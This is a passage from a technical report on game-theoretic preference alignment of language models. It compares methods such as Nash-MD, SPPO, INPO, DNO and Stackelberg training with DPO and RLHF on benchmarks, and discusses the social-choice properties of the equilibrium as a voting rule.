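Models trained with preference-game methods usually score higher on public benchmarks than models trained with DPO, but it is less clear that the game is the reason. These methods often also change where the responses come from, which model ranks them and how long the answers become, and a benchmark score does not separate these effects.

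### The first results

Munos and colleagues made an early comparison on summarizing Reddit posts. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they trained one policy with RLHF and the others with preference games. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries in pairs. RLHF beat the starting model 99% of the time. Plain self-play did no better than RLHF, winning 48.9% of comparisons with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The strongest policy came from Nash-MD with a weight of one-eighth on the reference in the opponent's blend. It beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, and no other policy in the comparison beat it.

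The size of the advantage depended on the judge. Self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time on the payoff used to train the game policies, which came from a smaller preference model and included the KL penalty. RLHF also learned from a separate reward model, which matched human ratings slightly less often than the preference model (about 76% against 78%). Munos and colleagues say this makes a fair comparison difficult, and that they wanted to show how the approach works in practice, not that it is superior.

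Later papers mostly report scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, usually GPT-4 Turbo. Because judges tend to favour long answers, researchers prefer the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to adjust for differences in length. Many papers also use Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions.

SPPO brought Mistral-7B-Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% in 2024, according to *Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that DNO brought another 7-billion-parameter model to 33%. These figures come from different starting models and training data, so they don't show which method is better.

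Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison for INPO. Every method started from the same model, built on Llama-3-8B, and trained for three rounds on new responses from the current policy. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
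| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO beat iterative DPO by 14.1 points on AlpacaEval when both used the preference model. But it also won by 9.3 points when both used a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose preferences cannot form a cycle. Without cycles, the highest-scoring response is also the equilibrium of the unpenalized game, so the two methods have the same target. Most of INPO's advantage therefore probably comes from something other than handling cycles, such as its loss function or the way it limits each step.

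The experiment also departed from the theory. The proof for INPO's loss requires two random responses from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues instead drew eight responses, ran a small tournament and trained on the best and the worst to get clearer training pairs.

### More players and different penalties

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B-it against a weighted mixture of its own earlier versions. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, this method, MNPO, scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval and 52.3% on Arena-Hard. INPO scored 56.1% and 48.0%, and DPO scored 54.4% and 45.6%. INPO led DPO by only 1.7 points on AlpacaEval here, possibly because the starting model already scored 50.2% and had less to gain.

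The preferences in this experiment came from a reward model, so MNPO's lead over INPO can't be due to cycles in the preferences either. Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which several policies learn from different reward models. The best of these policies reached 59.6% on AlpacaEval, but the equilibrium guarantees don't apply when players have different preferences. On AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition mathematics problems, the main version of MNPO scored 3.3% and the earlier methods all scored zero. That is a difference of one problem, which is weak evidence for the paper's claim of better mathematical reasoning.

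Other researchers have kept two players and changed the penalty. SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the original reference model. Tang and colleagues added one and raised SPPO's length-controlled win rate with Mistral-7B-Instruct from 28.5% to 35.4%. Their best penalty combined the usual KL divergence with the forward version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, which grows large when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference gives often. The usual version raised the raw win rate more, while the forward version made the responses shorter. *RSPO* (2025), a longer paper on the method, compares several penalties and strengths on AlpacaEval itself, so the best score may be high partly because it was picked from several results on the same benchmark.

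The penalty mattered much less for INPO. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.0 point with the preference model and 2.2 points with the reward model. Even without the penalty, INPO still limits how far each new policy moves from the previous one, and three rounds may be too few for a policy to drift far.

All of these experiments trained research models with at most 9 billion parameters. They do not show whether the gains carry over to larger models or whether developers use preference games to train the models they release.

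### An independent test of DNO

Most of these numbers come from the people who invented the methods. Tsai and colleagues instead re-implemented the practical version of DNO from its published description and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

In each of three rounds, the model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt. GPT-4o wrote a sixth and then scored all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. Tsai and colleagues paired answers that scored at least 5 with answers that scored at least two points lower. They required a gap of only one point when the model's answer beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. They then trained the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the current model as the reference, and mixed in some pairs from earlier rounds.

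The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o also acting as the judge.

| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
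| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B before training | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |
| DNO, round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.1% | 18.8% | 1,464 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the two were never compared directly. Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. Against an older baseline, GPT-4-0613, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 49.6% to 70.2%, while Mistral's peaked in the second round.

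DNO also worked when open-weight models did the scoring. With Llama 3.1 70B scoring, the smaller Llama reached 40.1% against GPT-4o, a gain 62% as large as the one it made with GPT-4o's scores. With Mistral Large scoring, Mistral 7B reached 16.3%, a gain 82% as large. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the sixth answer in these runs, so they claim only that scoring does not require a proprietary model.

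To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, they removed or changed one at a time, using Llama and a separate training configuration.

| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No answers from GPT-4o | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer scores higher | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
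| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Every change lowered the length-controlled score by 6 to 9 points, but most barely affected the raw score, so the conclusion depends on the length adjustment. Oddly, the adjustment raised the full procedure's score and lowered the score of the version without earlier pairs, even though the full procedure's answers were more than twice as long on average. A few extremely long answers could have distorted that average. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the adjustment for answers of this length.

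The evidence on earlier pairs is somewhat stronger. The version without them started from a different checkpoint, but a matched run from that checkpoint scored 9.9 points higher with length control and 3.5 points higher without length control.

Other settings mattered less. Varying the number of answers sampled per prompt from one to seven changed the length-controlled score by at most 2.1 points, and varying the required score gap from one to five points changed it by at most 2.4. The score-gap experiments used different training scripts and capped the number of training steps, and with the standard gap of two points they reached only 37.7%, compared with 43.9% for the full procedure in the table. Implementation details or chance can therefore make as much difference as removing GPT-4o's answers.

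Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each configuration only once, in 2024, with models that are now old, and that they do not know how much the results would vary between runs. Switching between two learning rates was enough to change the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. Their versions of SPPO and online DPO, which they tuned only a little, ended up worse than the starting model, and they draw no conclusions about either method.

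DNO's success here is also weak evidence for the preference game. The annotator gave each answer a single score, so the training pairs for a prompt could not form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues describe the practical method as an iterative form of DPO that differs mainly in how it builds its pairs. They did not test cyclic preferences or evaluate the average of the policies from all rounds, which is the policy that approaches equilibrium in theory.

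### What else could explain the gains?

Fresh samples account for part of the improvement. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO trained on new responses from the current policy each round and improved from 16.0% to 28.3% without a game objective. In a comparison between a game method and DPO on a fixed dataset, this gain counts toward the game method. Tsai and colleagues note that they could have checked for this effect by training ordinary DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, but they did not.

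Answers from a stronger model also help. Without GPT-4o's answers, DNO scored about the same as DPO trained on a fixed dataset, although the two runs differed in data and training time. INPO and MNPO made their gains without such answers, so they aren't essential.

The source of the preferences can also matter for reasons unrelated to cycles. Replacing the reward model with a preference model raised iterative DPO's score on Arena-Hard by 5.4 points, even though DPO assumes that a single score per response explains the preferences. Zhang and colleagues note that preference models are more accurate than reward models on a standard test. A more accurate ranking would help almost any training method.

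The judge's influence on the results may be the hardest to remove. In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote some of the answers, scored all of them, served as an opponent and judged the final contest. Tsai and colleagues cite research that measured how much judges favour models trained on related data. The bias averaged about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the result, and about 3% to 9% when the two models came from the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so they can't be subtracted from the DNO results, but some of the gain may come from learning to sound like GPT-4o.

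Changing the judge can change a score more than changing the method does. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 40.95% for Llama-3-8B trained with its modified version of SPPO, compared with 38.77% for the original. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the modified version scored 47.46%.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, guarded against this problem by using judges from three model families that were not used in training. On summaries of Reddit posts, they compared Nash-MD with a variant that also protects the policy against errors in the preference model. The variant won on between 49% and 73% of prompts, depending on the judge and the training setting. It beat Nash-MD in five of six comparisons, but the judges disagreed about which training setting was better.

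### Does a high score mean the policy is near equilibrium?

AlpacaEval measures how often a model beats one fixed opponent, but an equilibrium policy does not maximize that win rate. In the three-answer example, suppose the benchmark's opponent always gives C. The RLHF policy, which gives B 91% of the time, would win 72% of comparisons, while the equilibrium mixture would win exactly half. If the opponent always gave A, the RLHF policy would win only 41%, and the equilibrium mixture would still win half. Either policy could therefore rank first, depending on the opponent. A rising score does not show that a policy is approaching equilibrium, and a policy at equilibrium could have a mediocre score.

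The pairwise table from Munos and colleagues comes closer to the right measurement because each policy faces many opponents. Nash-MD's best policy lost to none of the 13 others and beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. The RLHF policy's duality gap, ignoring the KL penalty, is therefore at least about 0.20 as judged by PaLM 2.

Small artificial games allow exact measurements. Liu and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues tested algorithms in such games, as described in the previous section. Ahmed and colleagues built 60 games with three answers each, in which the majority preferences form a cycle. One majority is slim (51.5% to 54%) and the other two are large (75% to 90%), so a small error in the preference data is enough to reverse the slim one. The opponent in these games can choose both a competing policy and a limited change to the preferences. The ordinary equilibrium policy fell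 about 0.032 short of the best achievable worst-case payoff, while their robust policy came within 0.0014 of it. Policies trained to withstand large changes did worse than the ordinary equilibrium when the actual change was small.

These games have known cycles and a known optimum, but the comparison covers only two game methods and has no RLHF baseline. In the summarization experiment, only 1.4% of trios of summaries formed a cycle under the preference model used for training. The best Bradley-Terry fit differed from that model's preferences by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with about 17 in the three-answer example. A game method has little to gain from representing cycles on data like these.

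Among experiments on language models, the comparison between INPO and iterative DPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, but the two methods also differ in their loss and penalties. A cleaner test would use annotators whose majority preferences are known to form a cycle. It would give RLHF and the game method the same comparisons and amount of training, then train a new opponent against each finished policy.

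## Is the equilibrium a good target?

Even a model trained exactly to the equilibrium of the preference game gives people good answers only if the equilibrium is a sensible way to combine their votes. Voting theorists have studied this voting rule since the 1960s. It meets several criteria that reward maximization fails, but it gives little weight to how much people care and can leave a large minority with no influence on the result.

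### Maximal lotteries

A voting rule can choose its winner by a lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of winning, just as a policy gives each response a probability. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 studied maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the maximal lottery solves the preference game without a KL penalty, if an indifferent annotator counts as half a vote for each response. In the three-answer example, the maximal lottery is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C.

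A maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, but a reward model may not. When there isn't one, voting theorists use the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. In the three-answer example, A, B and C are all in the Smith set.

Suppose that we add two more answers, D and E, to the example, and everybody prefers D to E. In each group of annotators, 51% rank A, B and C above both D and E, and 49% rank them below. D therefore loses to A, B and C. But it beats E every time, so its average win rate against the other four answers is 62%, compared with 54% for B, the next best. A reward model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair gives D the highest score, and a policy that maximizes this reward always gives D. Without E, the policy would always give B. Adding D and E leaves the equilibrium unchanged at 50% A, 30% B and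 20% C.

An equilibrium policy never gives a response outside the Smith set. If a policy sometimes did, an opponent could give only that policy's responses inside the set, in the same relative proportions. The opponent would win half the time when the policy's response is also inside the set and more than half the time when it is outside. It would therefore win more than half the time overall, which is impossible against an equilibrium policy.

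Duplicated answers also mislead a reward model. If the three-answer example contains three wordings of A that annotators consider equally good, C has the highest average win rate (55%, against 49% for B), because C beats all three copies of A. The reward-maximizing answer changes from B to C, although nobody's opinion has changed. In the preference game, the copies have identical win rates, so the equilibrium gives them a combined 50%. This still holds with a KL penalty if the copies split the original's probability under the reference instead of adding to it. Language models can phrase almost any answer in many ways, so duplicates are common.

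### Does the payoff have to be the win probability?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, consider games that pay a player $\Psi(t)$ when a fraction $t$ of people prefer that player's response. They assume that no two different responses tie. The game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if a minority earns less than a tie and a majority earns at least as much as a tie. For payoffs that are continuous at one half, the game always stays within the Smith set if and only if

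$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(1/2) \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(1/2) \;\text{ for } t < 1/2$$

The first part requires a majority to gain exactly as much, relative to a tie, as the corresponding minority loses. The win probability $t$ and the log-odds, $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, satisfy both parts. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the game with log-odds payoffs has the same objective as unpenalized RLHF. Its equilibrium also stays within the Smith set when preferences do not follow that model.

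A learned preference model can be treated as a distorted payoff of this kind. It can therefore be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, if it gets the direction of each majority right and scores identical responses as ties. To stay within the Smith set, its probabilities for the two orders of a pair must also sum to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. Averaging the judgments over both orders would ensure it.

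These conditions allow many different mixtures. The table shows the equilibrium of the three-answer example under three payoffs. The last payoff is discontinuous at one half, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that its equilibrium also stays within the Smith set.

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Log-odds | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| 1 for any majority, −1 for any minority | 33% | 33% | 33% |

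### Can the mixture match the proportions of opinion?

None of these mixtures matches the annotators' first choices, which are 35% A, 40% B and 25% C. In a three-way cycle, an answer's share depends on how the other two answers do against each other. Suppose 10% of the annotators, all of whom rank A first, move C above B. B's equilibrium share then rises from 30% to 37.5%, even though B has lost support.

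When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. For example, if 51% of people prefer X to Y, both the equilibrium and the reward-maximizing policy always give X. Some researchers argue that a policy should instead give X 51% of the time and Y 49%, a goal called preference matching. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the matching policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$.

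Shi and colleagues prove that no suitable payoff rule can make the matching policy the only equilibrium in every case. They assume that the rule does not depend on the number of possible responses, $n$, and that two identical responses receive a constant payoff. For two different responses $i$ and $j$, they assume that the payoff is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, because comparisons reveal only this ratio under the Bradley-Terry model. If the rule can depend on $n$, one that works gives a payoff of $-\pi_j/\pi_i$ when response $i$ meets a different response $j$, and $n-1$ when a response meets itself. But for a language model, $n$ is extremely large and developers do not know its value.

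The theorem covers games without a KL penalty. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, a penalized game with log-odds payoffs reaches exactly the matching policy if beta is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. No usable language model is that uniform, so in practice the mixture would reflect the reference model's probabilities as well as people's opinions.

### How much does ignoring strength of preference cost?

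A vote for a response counts the same whether the voter cares a lot or hardly at all. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much worse off this can leave people. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$. The constant $\kappa$, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. (The paper calls this constant $\beta$, which this report uses for the KL coefficient.) Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

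The analysis treats one prompt at a time, with a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can represent any mixture. If developers limit the KL divergence from the reference, the best possible policy must respect the same limit. The equilibrium's distortion is then at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is about 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 2.53 at $\kappa = 5$. The proof uses the fact that for utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

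$$\sigma(\kappa(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; \kappa\left(\tfrac{u}{4} - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-1/2}{\kappa}$$

The equilibrium wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so averaging the inequality over people and responses gives $0 \leq U_{\text{eq}}/4 - \ell\, U_{\text{best}}$, where $U$ is average utility. The ratio $U_{\text{best}}/U_{\text{eq}}$ is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, which is the bound.

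No method can guarantee less distortion from one comparison per person. Suppose that $\kappa = 5$ and that 20% of people have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. The remaining 80% have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority chooses the special answer 99% of the time. The majority has only a weak preference against it and chooses it 38% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons overall. The other answers also tie with one another. The special answer's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but nothing in the comparisons identifies it. With several comparisons per person, a method could in principle detect that some people choose the same answer very consistently, but the preference game doesn't use this information.

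RLHF has weaker guarantees than the equilibrium. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the equilibrium's bound and, when $\kappa$ is large, at least about $\kappa$, which is twice the equilibrium's distortion. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example in which annotators mostly compare two answers with a third that the reference policy almost never gives. The policy can choose only between the first two, and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order because it learns mostly from how each compares with the third. Many copies of the third answer would have the same effect. If the pairs of responses are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited. Nobody has yet worked out its distortion when the comparisons come from the reference policy, which is closer to common practice.

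These are worst cases, and in a particular population the reward model may lead to a better choice than the equilibrium. In the earlier example with five annotators, two rank the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and three rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. If everyone values a first choice at 1, a second at 0.5 and a third at 0, the reward model's choice, $y_1$, has a higher average utility (0.7) than the Condorcet winner, $y_3$ (0.6).

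### Can the minority get something too?

The equilibrium mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. If a bare majority agrees on the best response, the equilibrium policy therefore always gives that response and never the ones other people prefer.

One remedy is to give different people different mixtures. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) keeps a separate lottery for each group of users and blends the lotteries of all the groups a person belongs to. Each comparison a person makes updates the lotteries of all their groups. With enough comparisons, the distortion bound for the whole population holds for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches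 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. In the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with a single preference game for everyone. An untrained policy that chose coffees at random scored 1.12, so the single game left some groups worse off than chance would have, even though it raised average utility. The study is exploratory, and the researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at a separate part of the data. The method requires the provider to know which groups a user belongs to.

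Another remedy is to show each user several responses. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how often a user would find at least one of $k$ responses as good as the single response of any rival policy. They prove that some policy, sampled $k$ times independently, achieves at least

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

against every rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. This is 67% with two responses and 90% with nine.

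Sampling repeatedly from the equilibrium of the ordinary preference game doesn't achieve this. If 51% of people prefer X to Y, every sample is X, and a rival that gives Y wins 49% of the time however many samples the user sees. Cai and Zheng instead define a game with $k+1$ players, in which each player submits one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. At an equilibrium where all players use the same policy, each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time by symmetry. A rival policy that replaces one player can't win more often than that, so the other $k$ responses satisfy the user at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time.

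With two responses per user, the new equilibrium gives X 50.5% of the time and Y 49.5%. About 75% of users then see the answer they prefer, compared with 51% under the ordinary equilibrium. A system that always showed one of each would satisfy everyone, but Cai and Zheng prefer independent samples because training a model to produce sets of responses is much harder. In the three-answer example, the new equilibrium is about 35% A, 38% B and 27% C, which is close to the distribution of annotators' first choices. Multiplayer methods such as MNPO do not have this property, because they reward a policy's average win rate against its opponents, and the ordinary equilibrium also solves that game.

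The case for mixing is stronger here than in the ordinary game, because users who see several responses can choose for themselves. Variety then helps even if there is a clear majority. When users see only one response, a mixed policy leaves it to chance who gets what they want, and a fixed response is better for the majority. But if there are several responses, users have to read them, or a separate model has to choose for them and may choose badly. A policy designed for nine responses guarantees only a 10% win rate if the user sees just one. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models.

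### Questions of fact and errors by the judge

Variety is welcome in poems and holiday suggestions, but a factual question usually has one right answer. If 70% of annotators recognize it, the equilibrium gives it every time, while preference matching would give wrong answers to 30% of users. In a second test, Brodkey and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 play sixteen personas and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Random choice did badly, with a worst-group distortion of 1.74, partly because two of the answers were wrong.

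However, the equilibrium does not protect against a mistaken majority. If 70% of annotators believe something false, a model at the equilibrium gives the false answer every time. If annotators' opinions on a factual question form a cycle, the model gives different users conflicting answers, with no sign that annotators disagree. A response that explained the disagreement might beat all the others, but the game can select it only if the model produces it.

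Small errors in the preference model can also greatly change the equilibrium when a majority is slim. Suppose the preference model in the three-answer example underestimates A's support against B. If the estimate is 50.1%, the equilibrium is about 62% A and 37% B. If it is 49.9%, B appears to be a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium is 100% B, even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B. A KL penalty makes this change gradual, but it doesn't correct the error.

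## Does it matter who moves first?

In the preference game, both players choose at the same time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would make no difference if one of them moved first, as long as one player's gain is always the other's loss and the follower sees the leader's strategy but not the answer drawn from it. The order can matter when either condition fails, as in the three arrangements below.

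| Leader | Follower | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that writes a first answer | A policy that reads this answer and writes another | Drafting and revising |
| The developer who chooses the reward | The policy that optimizes it | RLHF with a fixed reward model |
| The policy | The reward model, retrained on the policy's outputs | Iterative RLHF |

### A follower that sees the answer

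Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use two policies. The leader draws an answer $y$ from its policy $\pi$. The follower reads $y$ and draws its own answer $y'$ from a policy $\omega(\cdot\mid y)$. The leader's payoff is the probability that annotators prefer $y$, with a KL penalty for each player:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}\big[P(y\succ y')\big] + \beta_F D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big] - \beta_L D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

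The follower's penalty has a plus sign because the follower minimizes this expression. The game has exactly one solution if both coefficients are positive and the leader's reference gives every answer a nonzero probability.

Without the penalties, the leader gains nothing by mixing answers, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who has to show their hand first gains nothing by choosing it at random. The leader's best strategy is to give the answer that does best against its strongest reply. In the three-answer example, that answer is B.

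| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | Leader's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 35% |
| B | A | 40% |
| C | B | 25% |

The leader wins 40% of the time, but could guarantee 50% if the follower saw only its policy. In this example, each answer's win rate against its strongest reply equals the share of annotators who rank it first, so the leader chooses the answer that the largest group of annotators ranks first.

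The follower can also reply to its own answers. Starting from B, repeated refinement gives A, then C, then B again. If users keep asking until they see their favourite, 40% see it in the first answer, 75% within two and everyone within three. Three independent samples from the Nash equilibrium would include the favourite for only about 69% of users.

This works so well because the cycle passes through every answer. If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader gives it and the follower's best reply is to repeat it, so users who prefer something else never see their favourite. A single revision can also make things worse for some users. If the first draft is B and the revision is A, a majority prefers the revision, but the 40% of annotators who like B best like A least. A also loses to C 65% of the time, which is more often than B loses to any answer.

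### Do the revisions improve language models?

Pásztor and colleagues train both policies with an algorithm called StackelbergGDA. At each step, the leader's policy moves up the gradient of the objective and the follower's policy moves down it. In this two-timescale method, the follower takes larger steps, five times as large in the best configuration, so that it stays close to a best response while the leader changes slowly. In theory, the average of the policies over training converges, but the final policy is not guaranteed to.

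One network can play both leader and follower because the prompt specifies the role. The leader's prompt contains only the user's request, while the follower's also contains the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it.

Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a preference model estimated from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues with human ratings. They compared StackelbergGDA with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a standard RLHF algorithm. The table shows how often the preference model favoured the row's answers over the column's.

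| | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD | StackelbergGDA leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| StackelbergGDA leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| StackelbergGDA follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

StackelbergGDA's leader performed about as well as Nash-MD, and its follower performed better than both, but using the follower requires generating a second answer. Asking the other models for a second answer did not have the same effect. Judged by the preference model, Nash-MD's revisions of its own answers won 49.3% of comparisons with the originals, and RLOO's won 40.3%. The StackelbergGDA follower also improved on Nash-MD's answers, winning 60.0% of comparisons.

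However, neither baseline had any training in revision. The results therefore show that training a model to revise helps, but not that the leader has to learn at the same time. A useful additional baseline would be an ordinary RLHF policy trained to revise drafts from a frozen model.

In a larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on example answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 8.8%. After training, the leader scored 35.0% and the follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model built from the same starting point. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, the follower scored 61.9%, below the leader's 71.7% and the DPO model's 75.2%. The starting model also did worse on IFEval in the follower's role, possibly because the prompt was longer.

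### Choosing a reward for a policy with a KL penalty

In ordinary RLHF, the developer moves first by fixing a reward. The policy's best response is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A developer who knows this can work backward from the desired policy to a reward that would produce it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reward can differ from the user's true reward.

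In one example, the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. If $\beta = 1$ and the developer uses these values as the rewards, the fine-tuned policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the developer instead sets the rewards to 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the neutral answer's share rises to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

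The developer gains from exaggerating the reward because the policy's objective includes the KL penalty, while the developer's includes only the user's utility. If the developer's objective also included the penalty, both players would be maximizing the same thing and the true reward would be optimal. In the example, exaggeration raises the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.00. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the penalty reflects a real risk, such as reward hacking, or only preserves a bias in the reference model.

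For two answers, exaggeration is equivalent to lowering beta, because widening the reward gap from 1 to 3 has the same effect as dividing beta by 3. For larger sets of responses, Wang and colleagues find the best reward when all rewards must lie between 0 and a cap $R$. The cap limits how far the policy can move from the reference, because the policy can raise a response's probability relative to that of a zero-reward response by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$. Giving a response more weight raises the average utility only if its utility is above the current average, so the best reward is $R$ for every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy. It differs between prompts, so changing beta for all prompts would not have the same effect.

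In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold from ten sampled responses and replace the sharp jump with a smooth curve. They tested this reward by using it to steer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct during text generation, without changing the models' parameters. With a decoding method called ARGS, the average score on the original reward model rose by 0.10 to 0.32 points in four settings. Across all settings, GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as those from the unshaped reward 66.8% of the time on average. They have not tested the method in training. The method also assumes that the original reward model measures what users want, and a small error in its score near the threshold can make the difference between no reward and the maximum.

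### When the policy produces the data for the reward

A developer who retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs has a further reason to think ahead. The reward determines the policy, which in turn determines what the annotators compare. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, describe this as a bilevel optimization problem, which means that one optimization problem contains another as a constraint. With $\nu$ for the reward model's parameters and $\theta^*(\nu)$ for the parameters of the best policy under that reward, the problem is

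$$\max_{\nu}\; G\big(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_{\theta} V(\nu,\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the policy's expected reward, and $G$ measures how well the reward model predicts human preferences between that policy's outputs. Changing $\nu$ affects $G$ directly, by changing the predictions, and indirectly, by changing the policy's outputs. Ordinary reward model training ignores the indirect effect, but PARL includes it.

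In simulated robotics tasks, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not test it on language models. A weakness of the objective is that the reward model can improve its predictions by leading the policy to produce pairs that are easy to predict, which may not contain good answers.

Calculating the indirect effect also requires second derivatives of the policy's objective. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that this calculation relies on the loss being strongly convex, which it generally isn't in reinforcement learning. They instead let both sets of parameters vary freely and penalize the leader's objective when the policy falls short of a best response, which requires only first derivatives. Wang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using the known formula for the best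 response in the KL-penalized problem.

### When the reward model follows the policy

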